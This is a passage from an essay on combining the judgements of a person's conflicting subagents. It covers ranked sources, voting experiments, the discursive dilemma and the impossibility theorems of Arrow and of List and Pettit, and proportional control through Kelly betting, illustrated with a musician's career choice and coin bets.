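Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann illustrate this with a robot on a spacecraft that has lost contact with a feedback system on Earth. It needs to know whether the feedback program crashed or the system that retrieves its data became overloaded. In fact the program crashed and there was no overload. Three people give their views:

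- The programmer is sure that her code could not have failed and blames an overload.
- The manager has out-of-date information that the feedback system is working, and a salesman told her that overloads never happen.
- The technician knows that the feedback system crashed, but doesn't know whether there was an overload.

If all three have equal rank, the result is a conflict over everything. If the technician ranks above the manager and the manager above the programmer, the robot correctly concludes that the program crashed and that it can keep sending data. If the manager and the programmer share a rank below the technician, the robot still learns the true state of the system. It also learns that the two disagree about whether an overload would have occurred if the feedback system had been working.

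Recording conflicts preserves a distinction much like the one between indifference and a preference gap. If a group of friends are all indifferent between two films, a passer-by's recommendation might reasonably settle the choice, but it shouldn't if half of them strongly favour one film and half the other.

In the basic model, the number of sources on each side never matters. If a thousand top-ranked sources say one thing and one says the opposite, the result is the same conflict as if they were evenly split. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann therefore add a voting threshold. Among sources of the highest rank with an opinion on a pair of worlds, the group accepts a view only if a large enough share of that rank supports it. A threshold of zero accepts every opinion and produces many conflicts. A threshold of 100% requires unanimity and leaves the group agnostic on many questions. A threshold just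 above one half gives majority rule.

Agnostic sources count towards the total, so abstaining works as a vote against both views, which can have odd results. If one of ten top-ranked sources has an opinion and the other nine have none, a majority threshold rejects that opinion. But because one top-ranked source has an opinion, the rule also ignores every lower-ranked source, however many of them agree.

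Even with the threshold, lower-ranked subagents can't overrule a higher rank by being more numerous. In the group of five, ranking the 90% subagent above the others gives the same answers as the optimal weights. With six weaker subagents, the two methods differ when all six disagree with the expert. The six then have a 56% chance of being right, but the ranking still gives the expert's answer. A ranking requires less information than exact weights, but it follows one good source even when many modest sources together are more reliable.

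### An experiment with uninformed voters

Condorcet himself doubted that a very large assembly could consist of very enlightened people. In *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2014) quote him on this and test what people do when becoming informed has a cost.

They recruited 266 students in Mexico City and put them in committees of three or seven. In each round, a coin toss selected one of two jars, one with eight red balls and four blue, the other with eight blue and four red. The committee had to identify the jar. Before voting, each member could privately pay between 1 and 100 points to see the colour of one ball, which would match the jar's majority colour two thirds of the time. Members then voted red, voted blue or abstained, without talking to each other. Each member received 1,000 points if the committee's decision was correct. Most students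 played 25 rounds, with new committees each time.

In theory, members who hadn't looked at a ball should have abstained under majority rule and left the decision to those who had. Most of them voted anyway:

| Under majority rule | Three members: predicted | Three members: observed | Seven members: predicted | Seven members: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who paid for information | 56% | 33% | 39% | 33% |
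| Uninformed members who voted | 0% | 76% | 0% | 61% |
| Correct decisions | 67% | 60% | 71% | 63% |

One person who looked at a single ball and decided alone would have been right 67% of the time, more often than committees of either size. Committees that needed unanimity to overturn a default option did worse still, at 56%.

Uninformed votes explain only part of the shortfall in accuracy. If the same third of members had looked at a ball and everyone else had abstained, committees of three would have been right about 62% of the time and committees of seven about 69%. So most of the small committees' shortfall came from too few members paying for information. Uninformed votes may have lowered the large committees' accuracy by about six percentage points, although the standard error on their observed accuracy is four points.

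Elbittar and colleagues suggest that some people trust their hunches about the jar, and so see no need to pay for evidence or to abstain. Their statistical model classified about 40% of the students as voters of this kind, and students who often voted uninformed tended to buy less information. The experiment studied groups of people who paid separately and couldn't see what the others knew, so it supports claims about subagents only by analogy. A person deciding about her own career can at least check which of her hunches have evidence behind them before she counts them.

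## Majority votes on connected questions

Even if she counts only well-founded judgements, a majority vote can mislead her. The majority's answers to logically connected questions can contradict each other even when every subagent's own answers are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the orchestra will survive only if the city renews its grant (P) and audiences hold up (Q). Three of the musician's subagents vote on P, on Q, and on "P and Q":

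| | P: city renews grant | Q: audiences hold up | P and Q: orchestra survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audience sceptic | Yes | No | No |
| City sceptic | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If she follows the majority on every question, she believes that the city will pay, that audiences will hold up, and that the orchestra will fail anyway.

Lewis Kornhauser named this pattern the doctrinal paradox in 1992, as Alabert and Farré recount in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018). In the usual legal example, three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty and whether he broke it. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the pattern the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that forms judgements on connected questions.

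Accurate subagents make the pattern less likely but do not rule it out. If P and Q are both true, and each subagent independently judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, the probability of the pattern is 6 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2², or about 10%. At 90% accuracy, it is about 4%. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much the paradox matters in practice.

### Trading around a Condorcet cycle

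Majorities can also contradict themselves when subagents rank options. Suppose the musician could also teach music, and three of her desires rank the careers as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Law | Teaching | Orchestra |
| Free time | Teaching | Orchestra | Law |
| Prestige | Orchestra | Law | Teaching |

By two to one, her desires favour law over teaching, teaching over the orchestra, and the orchestra over law. This is a Condorcet cycle, like Ursula's in the earlier example.

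Suppose she has a teaching job, and each change of career costs $100, which is too little to alter any desire's ranking. A majority of her desires supports paying to move to law, then to the orchestra, then back to teaching. This money pump leaves her in her original job with $300 less, which is worse by the standards of all three desires. She could foresee this and refuse the first move, but then she would not be following the majority at every step.

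A cycle cannot occur if every set of three options includes one that no subagent ranks first among the three, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks last. This condition comes from the economist Amartya Sen, and Pini, Rossi and colleagues give it in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*. The table does not meet it, because every career appears once in every position. If prestige ranked teaching above law, no desire would put teaching last, and majority rule would rank teaching first, the orchestra second and law third.

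### Two impossibility theorems

Would a cleverer rule than majority voting avoid these contradictions? Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining judgements on connected propositions can meet four conditions, which Moen (2021) quotes in *Eliminating Group Agency*. In plain words, they are:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any judgements the subagents might hold, as long as each subagent is consistent and has a view on every proposition.
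- **Collective rationality:** the combined judgements are also consistent and leave no proposition undecided.
- **Anonymity:** every subagent counts equally.
- **Systematicity:** the verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

The votes on the orchestra are enough to prove this for three subagents. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict depends only on the number of votes in favour. Whenever P gets two votes, "not P" gets one, and the rule must accept exactly one of them. It therefore accepts either every proposition with two votes and none with one, or the reverse. It contradicts itself in the first case by accepting both P and Q but rejecting "P and Q", and in the second by rejecting both P and Q but accepting "P and Q".

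Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rankings. With at least two subagents and three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted rankings:** the rule works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- **A complete and transitive result:** the combined ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- **Pareto condition:** if every subagent prefers one option to another, so does the whole.
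- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the whole ranks two options depends only on how the subagents rank those two. (This is a different requirement from the independence axiom for lotteries.)
- **No dictator:** there is no subagent whose strict preferences always prevail.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) explains that without it, someone who controls the agenda could change the choice between two options by adding or removing a third.

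The three careers show why the conditions clash. Suppose security and free time always get their way when they agree, as they do under majority rule. Both prefer teaching to the orchestra, so the whole must too, and it must also compare law with teaching. If it ranks teaching above law, free time has prevailed against the other two desires. Otherwise law is at least as good as teaching, and therefore better than the orchestra, so security has prevailed against the other two. Under independence, whichever desire prevailed would win the same comparison however the desires ranked the remaining career. The full proof uses the Pareto condition to extend that desire's power to every pair of options, and similar reasoning shows that any group with such power contains a single desire that has it alone, a dictator.

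Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that if we drop only transitivity from Arrow's conditions, some set of rankings will produce a cycle through every available option.

### Ways out, and who gains power

The musician could let her subagents vote only on P and Q, and deduce the rest. She would then expect the orchestra to survive. But this method gives power to whoever decides which questions count as premises. It can also commit her to a conclusion that every subagent rejects. Moen cites a case of Pettit's in which a conclusion requires three premises. Each of three members rejects a different premise, and therefore the conclusion, but every premise passes by two to one, so the group must accept the conclusion.

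Voting on premises also rewards insincere votes. The audience sceptic thinks the city will pay but the orchestra will fail. By voting against P, it can defeat both P and the conclusion. Moen argues that we should expect people in groups to do this. A hypothesis can't vote insincerely, but a motive might have a similar effect. For instance, fear of poverty might make the musician doubt the grant.

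If the subagents vote only on the conclusion, the musician will expect the orchestra to fail. Under this rule, doubters can defeat a conclusion together even if they doubt different premises. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* defends this result by arguing that two judges who would acquit for different reasons still agree that there was no breach. But a majority accepts each premise, so the musician couldn't say why she expects failure, and she wouldn't know whether to lobby the city or sell tickets.

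She could also take the questions in order and let earlier answers settle later ones. If she first asks about P and Q separately, she concludes that the orchestra will survive. If she starts with "P and Q" and then asks about P, she concludes that it will fail because audiences will fall. If she asks about Q second, she concludes that it will fail because the city won't pay. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses among three conclusions. The order also determines which career wins. If she holds a vote between two careers and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

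Another way out is to leave some questions undecided. List and Pettit showed that if there are k propositions and each needs a majority of more than (k − 1)/k to be accepted, the accepted propositions are always consistent. With three propositions, each needs more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member is consistent. But a minority of one third can block any verdict. List and Pettit dismissed the rule because a group would often have no view. In the orchestra example, the musician would have no verdict on any of the three questions.

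Giving some subagents more votes does not always remove the dilemma. With weights of 4, 3 and 3, it remains because any two subagents still outvote the third. If ties cannot occur, a weighted majority is guaranteed to avoid the dilemma only when one subagent has more than half of the total weight.

### Which vote is more accurate

Alabert and Farré compare voting on the premises ("issue-by-issue") with voting on the conclusion ("case-by-case"). They assume that the premises P and Q are each true or false, and that an odd number of voters judge them independently. Every voter has the same accuracy, above one half, on both premises, and a voter's judgement of one premise does not affect their judgement of the other.

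They count two kinds of error: rejecting "P and Q" when it is true, and accepting it when it is false. For false acceptances they use the worst case, in which exactly one premise is true. Their figures for 11 voters are:

| Accuracy on each premise | Accepts a true "P and Q": issue-by-issue | Accepts a true "P and Q": case-by-case | Accepts a false "P and Q": issue-by-issue | Accepts a false "P and Q": case-by-case |
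|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 17% | 19% | 3% |
| 70% | 85% | 47% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 83% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Issue-by-issue voting accepts more true conclusions and more false ones. Alabert and Farré prove that if accepting a false conclusion is as bad as rejecting a true one, issue-by-issue voting is better for any odd number of voters from three upwards and any voter accuracy above one half.

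Case-by-case voting does badly when the conclusion "P and Q" is true, because a voter who gets either premise wrong votes against it. At 70% accuracy on each premise, each voter accepts a true "P and Q" only 0.7², or 49%, of the time. Adding voters then makes the group more likely to reject it, even though the majority on each premise becomes more reliable, by Condorcet's theorem. Above an accuracy of about 71%, the square root of one half, larger groups get the conclusion right under either procedure.

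Case-by-case voting can be better when a false acceptance is much worse than a false rejection, for example when a false acceptance means convicting an innocent person. With 11 voters at 60% accuracy, issue-by-issue voting is best until a false acceptance is about 2.3 times as bad as a false rejection, and case-by-case voting is best above about 4.6 times. At 90% accuracy, these ratios rise to about 23 and 2,000. Between the two ratios, the best of the rules studied is a compromise that accepts "P and Q" if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q.

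Alabert and Farré claim to solve the paradox completely, though they concede that their use of the worst case is somewhat arbitrary. Their solution also requires knowing how accurate the voters are and how bad each error is. The figures in the table don't apply if the musician's subagents have all read the same accounts, but the method can handle that dependence if she can estimate it.

### When the result may be incomplete

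Arrow's theorem requires the combined ranking to compare every pair of options. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) shows that the theorem no longer holds if some pairs may be left unranked. Its counterexample is a rule that ranks one option at least as high as another only if every subagent does. The resulting ranking is always transitive, and the rule satisfies the Pareto condition and independence without having a dictator. For the three careers, the rule leaves every pair unranked, because no two careers come in the same order for all three desires.

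Endriss and Grandi prove that, even with this escape, only oligarchies meet the remaining conditions when there are three or more options. In an oligarchy, the result contains exactly the comparisons on which all members of a fixed group of subagents agree. If the group includes every subagent, each can veto any comparison, and if it has only one member, that member is a dictator.

The musician eventually has to choose a career, so she may want the result to identify a best option even if it leaves some lower options unranked relative to each other. Pini and colleagues studied results in which all the top options are equally good, or all the bottom options equally bad. With this requirement, an Arrow-type theorem holds again. Any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and independence must have a "weak dictator", a subagent whose strict preferences the result never contradicts, although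 it may leave the two options in question unranked. Endriss and Grandi derive a full dictatorship from a similar requirement and the further assumption that the result never includes a comparison that no subagent makes.

Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, go further and require a complete result from incomplete rankings, arguing that a choice must eventually be made. Under mild extra conditions, even a dictatorship then fails. Suppose the dictator has no opinion about the careers, and the rule ranks law above teaching and teaching above the orchestra. The dictator then comes to prefer the orchestra to law and forms no other opinion. If nobody else changes their mind, the rule must still rank law above teaching and teaching above the orchestra, by independence. By transitivity, it must then rank law above the orchestra, which contradicts the dictator's only preference.

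### Do these conditions apply within one person?

Some of the conditions look like rules of fairness, which a person may not need to apply to her own desires. List and Pettit reject unequal votes partly for democratic reasons, but it isn't obvious that the musician's fear of poverty should get equal weight. If she always put security first, that desire would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but her preferences would be consistent and no person would have lost a vote. On questions of fact, following one expert can be the most accurate rule, as in the earlier group of five.

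She may also have reason to drop independence. The distance between two careers in a desire's ranking can suggest how strong the preference between them is, but independence prevents her from using this information. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend giving up independence in response to a related problem about comparing different people's well-being.

There are also reasons for the conditions besides fairness. List and Pettit also object to unequal votes because the group loses information its members hold, and a person who listens to only one part of herself can lose information too. Without independence, a recruiter could change a person's choice between law and teaching by mentioning a third career that she would never take.

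Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman applied Arrow's reasoning to a single reasoner in 1991. As Endriss and Grandi describe it, they wanted to explain why attempts to unify different patterns of common-sense inference had failed. One pattern suggests that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and another suggests that he wasn't, because he was a Republican. Doyle and Wellman required the combined ranking to include every pair that at least one pattern ranks, but they didn't require it to be complete. Together with the Pareto condition and independence, this requirement was enough to produce a dictator.

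Consistency may matter more within one person than in a group. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) describes a long line of work that escapes Arrow's theorem by weakening transitivity, which some economists consider Arrow's least defensible requirement for a society. The musician has more reason to keep transitivity, since she pays for each trade around the cycle. It is less clear whether her preferences should also be complete. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann think completeness arguably suits one agent's preferences but not the combined preferences of several, and a person made up of subagents is both one agent and several.

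Equal votes therefore seem hardest to justify within one person, where transitivity seems easiest to justify. She can also use degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no votes, an option neither theorem covers. Suppose the optimist gives P and Q credences of 0.9 each, each sceptic gives 0.9 to the premise it accepts and 0.2 to the other, and all three treat the premises as independent. Their average credence is about 0.67 in P, 0.67 in Q and 0.39 in "P and Q". These averages are consistent, since two things can each be likely without being likely to happen together.

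Averaging can still waste evidence. Another commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* recalls an example in which two people each privately see the flip of a different coin. If both see heads, each has a credence of 0.5 that both coins landed heads, and the average is also 0.5. If they told each other what they saw, they would be certain.

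## Giving each belief control in proportion to its probability

An agent can also use its credences to divide control of the money. Under proportional control, a belief held with 60% confidence directs 60% of the money, and competing beliefs direct the other 40%.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and give each charity a share of their donations equal to their credence in the theories that recommend it. They write that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* proposes dividing a person's resources among the moral theories she finds credible and letting each theory control how its share is used.

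### The three bettors again

The coin bet from *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* shows how such shares work. Garrabrant's heads-self puts $60 of his $100 on heads, and his tails-self puts $40 on tails. At even odds, $40 on each side cancels out, which leaves a net bet of $20 on heads. Kelly and Marge divide their money in the same way:

| | Money | Credence in tails | Staked on heads | Staked on tails | Net bet | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails |
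|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | 0.40 | $60 | $40 | $20 on heads | $120 | $80 |
| Kelly | $100 | 0.90 | $10 | $90 | $80 on tails | $20 | $180 |
| Garrabrant and Kelly together | $200 | 0.65 (average) | $70 | $130 | $60 on tails | $140 | $260 |
| Marge | $200 | 0.65 | $70 | $130 | $60 on tails | $140 | $260 |

Marge now bets what the other two bet between them. At even odds, a bettor with wealth w and credence p in an outcome ends up with 2pw if that outcome occurs. Summed over a group, this is twice the group's total wealth times its wealth-weighted average credence. A single bettor with that total wealth and that average credence would end up with the same amount.

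The newcomer with $26 and a credence of 0.9 in tails therefore gains no extra influence by joining the group, which has $100 and a credence of 0.6 in heads. If she stays outside, the group bets $20 on heads and she bets $20.80 on tails, a net bet of 80 cents on tails. If she joins, the merged group makes the same net bet. Under the all-or-nothing rule, her joining moved the net bet from $74 on heads to $126 on tails.

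Splitting a hypothesis makes no difference either. When Sophie's utilitarianism turns out to be two theories, they still control 60% between them.

### Why the shares equal the probabilities

Kelly betting means betting to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Equal proportional gains add equal amounts to the logarithm, so going from $50 to $100 counts for as much as going from $100 to $200. The logarithm also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor never risks everything on an outcome that might not occur.

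Suppose that a winning dollar on heads returns h dollars, including the stake, and a winning dollar on tails returns t dollars. The odds are fair, in the sense that the house takes no cut, if 1/h + 1/t = 1. At even odds, h and t are both 2. With fair odds, a bettor can hold money back by placing bets that cancel, so we can treat him as staking everything, with a share a on heads and 1 − a on tails. For each dollar he starts with, he ends up with ha after heads and t(1 − a) after tails. If his credence in heads is p, his expected logarithm is

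p log(ha) + (1 − p) log(t(1 − a)) = p log a + (1 − p) log(1 − a) + p log h + (1 − p) log t.

The last two terms don't depend on how he divides his money. The derivative of the rest is p/a − (1 − p)/(1 − a), which is zero when a = p. So the share of his wealth he stakes on each outcome should equal that outcome's probability, and the same holds with more than two outcomes.

The rule is named after J. L. Kelly, who derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over an unreliable private wire while he can still place bets. Kelly remarked that at fair odds this gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". The odds still affect what he wins, and so his net bet. If a winning dollar earned a profit of 50 cents on heads and two dollars on tails, Garrabrant would again stake $60 on heads and $40 on tails. He would have $90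 after heads and $120 after tails, the same as if he had bet just $10 on tails and nothing on heads. The all-in bettor would put all $100 on tails at those odds.

### The cost of a single bet

Garrabrant's expected wealth under proportional control is 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 80, or $104, compared with $120 if he goes all in. He gives up $16 in expected wealth so that the tails-self has $80 instead of nothing. At even odds, his net stake is (2p − 1) × $100 if p is above one half, which gives these results:

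| Credence in heads | Net stake | Wealth if tails | Expected wealth | Expected wealth if all in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2 | $98 | $100.04 | $102 |
| 0.60 | $20 | $80 | $104 | $120 |
| 0.75 | $50 | $50 | $125 | $150 |
| 0.99 | $98 | $2 | $196.04 | $198 |

The stake now grows with the strength of the belief. At a credence of 0.51, the bettor gives up $1.96 in expected wealth to avoid a 49% chance of losing everything, a price many people would think low. The cost is highest at a credence of 0.75, at $25.

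### What happens over many bets

The usual argument for Kelly betting concerns repeated bets. Suppose Garrabrant makes ten such bets in a row, reinvesting whatever he has. If he goes all in each time, he ends up with $102,400 if all ten flips land heads, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and with nothing otherwise. His expected wealth is $619. With proportional stakes, his expected wealth is only $148, but he has $122 if six of the ten flips land heads, as he expects, and still has about $11 if none do.

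J. L. Kelly proved that a gambler who stakes everything on every bet will, with probability one, go broke if he plays indefinitely. He also proved that someone who stakes in proportion to the probabilities will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes some other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The argument depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. Kelly wrote that if the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week and he couldn't bet his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

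The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of Kelly betting but rejected the advice to bet that way. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, reprinted in 2011, he concedes that over enough plays, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly beat someone who acts on "my own tastes for risk". But a strategy that almost certainly finishes ahead may not have the highest expected utility, and his 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, criticises people who treat one as a substitute for the other. *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* makes the similar point that most arguments from repeated bets assume we care about typical outcomes, and someone who cares about averages can reject that assumption.

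A bettor can lose most of their money even over a long series of favorable bets. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation in which a Kelly bettor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 repetitions, the median final wealth was $17,269 and 87% of the runs finished ahead, but the worst finished with $18. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, grants that Samuelson's points are correct and treats them as advice to be careful.

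Garrabrant's argument applies even to choices that people face only once, because if the tails-self owns 40% of the money, it owns that share in a single bet too. This also means that J. L. Kelly's theorem about repeated play doesn't support the argument, which depends entirely on whether possible selves can own anything.

### Bets between beliefs

Suppose the coin lands heads. Garrabrant now has $120 and Kelly has $20. They started with equal amounts, and the ratio is now 6 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the same ratio, because Garrabrant gave heads a probability of 0.6 and Kelly gave it 0.1, so heads is six times as likely if he is right as if she is.

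Marge, who had thought Garrabrant and Kelly equally likely to be right, should now give Garrabrant's view a probability of 6/7 and Kelly's 1/7. Her credence that the next flip will land heads becomes (6/7) × 0.6 + (1/7) × 0.1, or 37/70, about 0.53. She has $140 left, so she stakes $74 on heads and $66 on tails, a net bet of $8 on heads. Garrabrant bets a net $24 on heads and Kelly a net $16 on tails, which also comes to $8 on heads. Neither of them changed their mind about the coin, but the money that moved between them changed their combined bet in the same way that updating changed Marge's.

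We can separate the first round into two bets. If Garrabrant and Kelly had shared their joint bet with the house equally, each would have staked $30 on tails and had $70 left after heads. Garrabrant finished with $50 more than that and Kelly with $50 less, as if they had also bet $50 against each other, he on heads and she on tails. The bet with the house determines how much money the pair has, and the bet between them determines how much of it each controls. Garrabrant suggests that we can think of any Bayesian agent as a collection of such bettors, who bet credence instead of money.

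Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove the general result for a market where traders bet only with one another and the price adjusts until the bets balance. If every trader is a Kelly bettor who takes the price as given, the market's probability for an event is the average of the traders' credences, weighted by wealth. If the event occurs, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their credence in it to the market's probability. The traders' shares of the wealth therefore update by Bayes' rule, as if each share were the credence that the trader is right.

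They also simulated a market of 100 traders with equal starting wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about how often an event occurs. After 15 rounds in which the event occurred ten times, the traders whose beliefs were near 2/3 were the richest. Although no trader's beliefs changed, the market as a whole learned, and the distribution of wealth closely matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with no view and watched the same 15 rounds.

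The market also predicts almost as well as its best trader when no trader's model of the world is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure a forecaster's error in a round as ln(1/q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Over any number of rounds, the market's total error exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of the wealth. With five subagents that start with equal wealth, the excess is at most ln 5, or about 1.6. For meta-induction, which uses a different measure of error, the guaranteed limit on the total excess grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

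Like averaging, though, betting doesn't pool evidence that the bettors keep to themselves. The two people who each saw a different coin land heads have the same credence, so they have nothing to bet about.

### When the house takes a cut

So far, betting on both sides has cost nothing, but it loses money if the house pays only 95 cents in winnings for each dollar staked. If Garrabrant's two selves bet separately, the heads-self's $60 becomes $117 after heads and the tails-self's $40 becomes $78 after tails. If each withdrew the $40 that the other's bet cancels, leaving a single bet of $20 on heads, Garrabrant would have $119 after heads or $80 after tails, so both selves would be $2 better off.

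Garrabrant shares the gains by Nash bargaining, which in its simplest form chooses the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get without agreement. Here each self's gain is its wealth, measured from zero, and its bargaining weight is its probability. If H is his wealth after heads and T his wealth after tails, the selves maximise H^0.6 × T^0.4. The logarithm of this is 0.6 log H + 0.4 log T, the expected logarithm of wealth, so the bargain leads to Kelly betting.

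With a stake of x dollars on heads, H is 100 + 0.95x and T is 100 − x. Setting the derivative of the expected logarithm to zero gives

(0.6 × 0.95)/(100 + 0.95x) = 0.4/(100 − x),

so 57 − 0.57x = 40 + 0.38x, and x = 17/0.95, or about $17.89. He has $117 after heads and about $82.11 after tails. The stake is lower than $20 because the tails-self gains a full dollar for each dollar he doesn't bet, while the heads-self loses only 95 cents.

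| | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails |
|---|---|---|
| The selves bet separately | $117 | $78 |
| They cancel $40 on each side | $119 | $80 |
| They bargain | $117 | $82.11 |

Compared with separate bets, the tails-self gets the whole saving. This division depends on measuring each self's gains against having no money, rather than against what it would get by betting separately.

J. L. Kelly had already worked out the best stakes for a racetrack that keeps part of the money, and his formula gives the same $17.89. By the same formula, the bettor Kelly stakes about $79.47 on tails, so the pair's net bet on tails is 79.47 − 17.89, or about $61.58. Marge, with $200 and a credence of 0.65, stakes only about $56.32 on tails, so she no longer matches the pair once there is a fee and everyone bets with the house separately.

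The fee also makes the updating violate Bayes' rule. After heads, Garrabrant would have $117 and Kelly about $20.53, a ratio of 5.7 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

Both problems disappear if the two can bet with each other without a fee, as Garrabrant suggests a Bayesian's selves might. Suppose Kelly places $23.16 of her bet with Garrabrant, on the same terms that the house offers. She is no worse off, and he gets slightly better than even odds on heads, since he risks $22 to win $23.16, and $22 is exactly his Kelly stake at those odds. She places the remaining $56.32 with the house, which is Marge's bet to the cent. After heads, Garrabrant has $123.16 and Kelly has $20.53, again a ratio of 6 to 1. So with a fee, it does matter where we draw the boundaries between agents, unless the members can trade freely among themselves. One person's hypotheses can presumably trade this way more easily than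 two gamblers can.

### Deferring to an outside view

Many gamblers and investors find Kelly betting too risky and stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. This is called fractional Kelly betting, or half Kelly betting when the fraction is one half. In Ziemba's simulation, half Kelly betting reduced the median final wealth from $17,269 to $8,043, but 95% of the runs finished ahead instead of 87%, and the worst run ended with $145 instead of $18.

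A bettor might also bet less because he gives some weight to other people's beliefs. Suppose Garrabrant's own credence in heads is 0.6, but the market's odds imply a probability of 0.5, and he thinks either might be right. If he averages the two and bets on a credence of 0.55, he stakes $10 instead of $20. Garrabrant describes this as dividing himself into two agents with $50 each. One makes a Kelly bet on his own view, and the other trusts the market, so it has no reason to bet.

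Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this works for any fraction. If the market's probability is m, someone with credence p who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with credence λp + (1 − λ)m. They suggest setting λ to t/(t + t′), where t is the number of observations behind the bettor's credence and t′ is the number she thinks are behind the market's probability. For example, a bettor who has seen 20 flips and thinks the market's probability is based on 60 would stake a quarter of the Kelly amount.

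This lets the size of a bet depend on epistemic standing as well as credence. Of the two bettors with a credence of 0.51 in heads, the one who had watched a million flips could stake nearly the full $2, and the one who thought the coin looked bent could stake almost nothing. In a market of fractional Kelly bettors, each trader's belief counts in proportion to their wealth multiplied by λ, so a hesitant trader has less effect on the price. But traders choose their own λ, and an ignorant trader who feels certain will choose 1.

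Deference can be justified. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts outperformed 99.7% of the participants.

A half Kelly bettor defers by the same amount whatever the results, so he is not just a Kelly bettor with more modest beliefs. Suppose Garrabrant bets $10 and the coin lands heads. The half of him that bet now has $60 and the half that didn't has $50. Bayes' rule would keep this division, so his own view would get 55% of the weight and he would stake $12 on the next flip. A half Kelly bettor instead divides the $110 equally again and stakes $11, which moves $5 from the half that was right to the half that deferred. After ten heads in a row, his own view would have 86% of the weight under Bayes' rule but still 50% under half Kelly betting.

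Garrabrant calls this a subsidy to his deference and thinks it may be reasonable for someone who doubts that he updates correctly. A fixed fraction protects a person from becoming overconfident after a lucky streak, but if she is better than the market, she never learns it. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose adjusting λ according to results instead. If she starts by giving herself and the market equal weight, she can never lose more than half of her wealth, since only half of it ever backs her own view.

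### Beliefs that keep their share

Proportional control gives a badly supported hypothesis its full share of control until evidence removes it, which can take a long time. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time. Kelly's belief that it lands tails 90% of the time is so far off that her wealth will typically drop to a hundredth of Garrabrant's within about seven flips. A bettor who wrongly thinks the coin is fair would typically take around 230 flips to fall that far behind Garrabrant.

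Some beliefs are tested too late to guide the choice, or are never tested. The musician will find out whether the orchestra survives only after she has chosen. A donor might give 10% of her money to a moral theory because one book persuaded her. No event shows which moral theory is true, so the theory will never lose a bet, and its share will fall only if she comes to think less of the argument. Fractional Kelly betting is of limited help here, because she has to know which beliefs to distrust before she can reduce their stakes.

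Proportional control therefore limits the damage a weak belief can do, though it includes no test of whether a belief is weak. A hunch with a credence of 0.51 gets 51% of the control over a decision, rather than all of it as under majority rule.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Money is easy to divide 60/40, but the musician must either join an orchestra or not. If a choice comes up often, a person can alternate between the hypotheses. Someone torn between two ways of practising could use one of them three days in five. Alternating between careers is slow and very expensive.

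In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant instead recommends a lottery called Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the credence that it is the best one. The derivation is the same as for the coin. If the musician has credence 0.6 in survival and joins the orchestra with probability a, then a^0.6 × (1 − a)^0.4 is highest when a is 0.6. Each hypothesis has a chance of being drawn equal to its credence, but the one drawn determines the musician's whole career.

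For a single choice, giving each belief control in proportion to its probability is less accurate than following the majority. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who predicts heads with probability 0.6 is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If she always predicted heads, she would be right 60% of the time.

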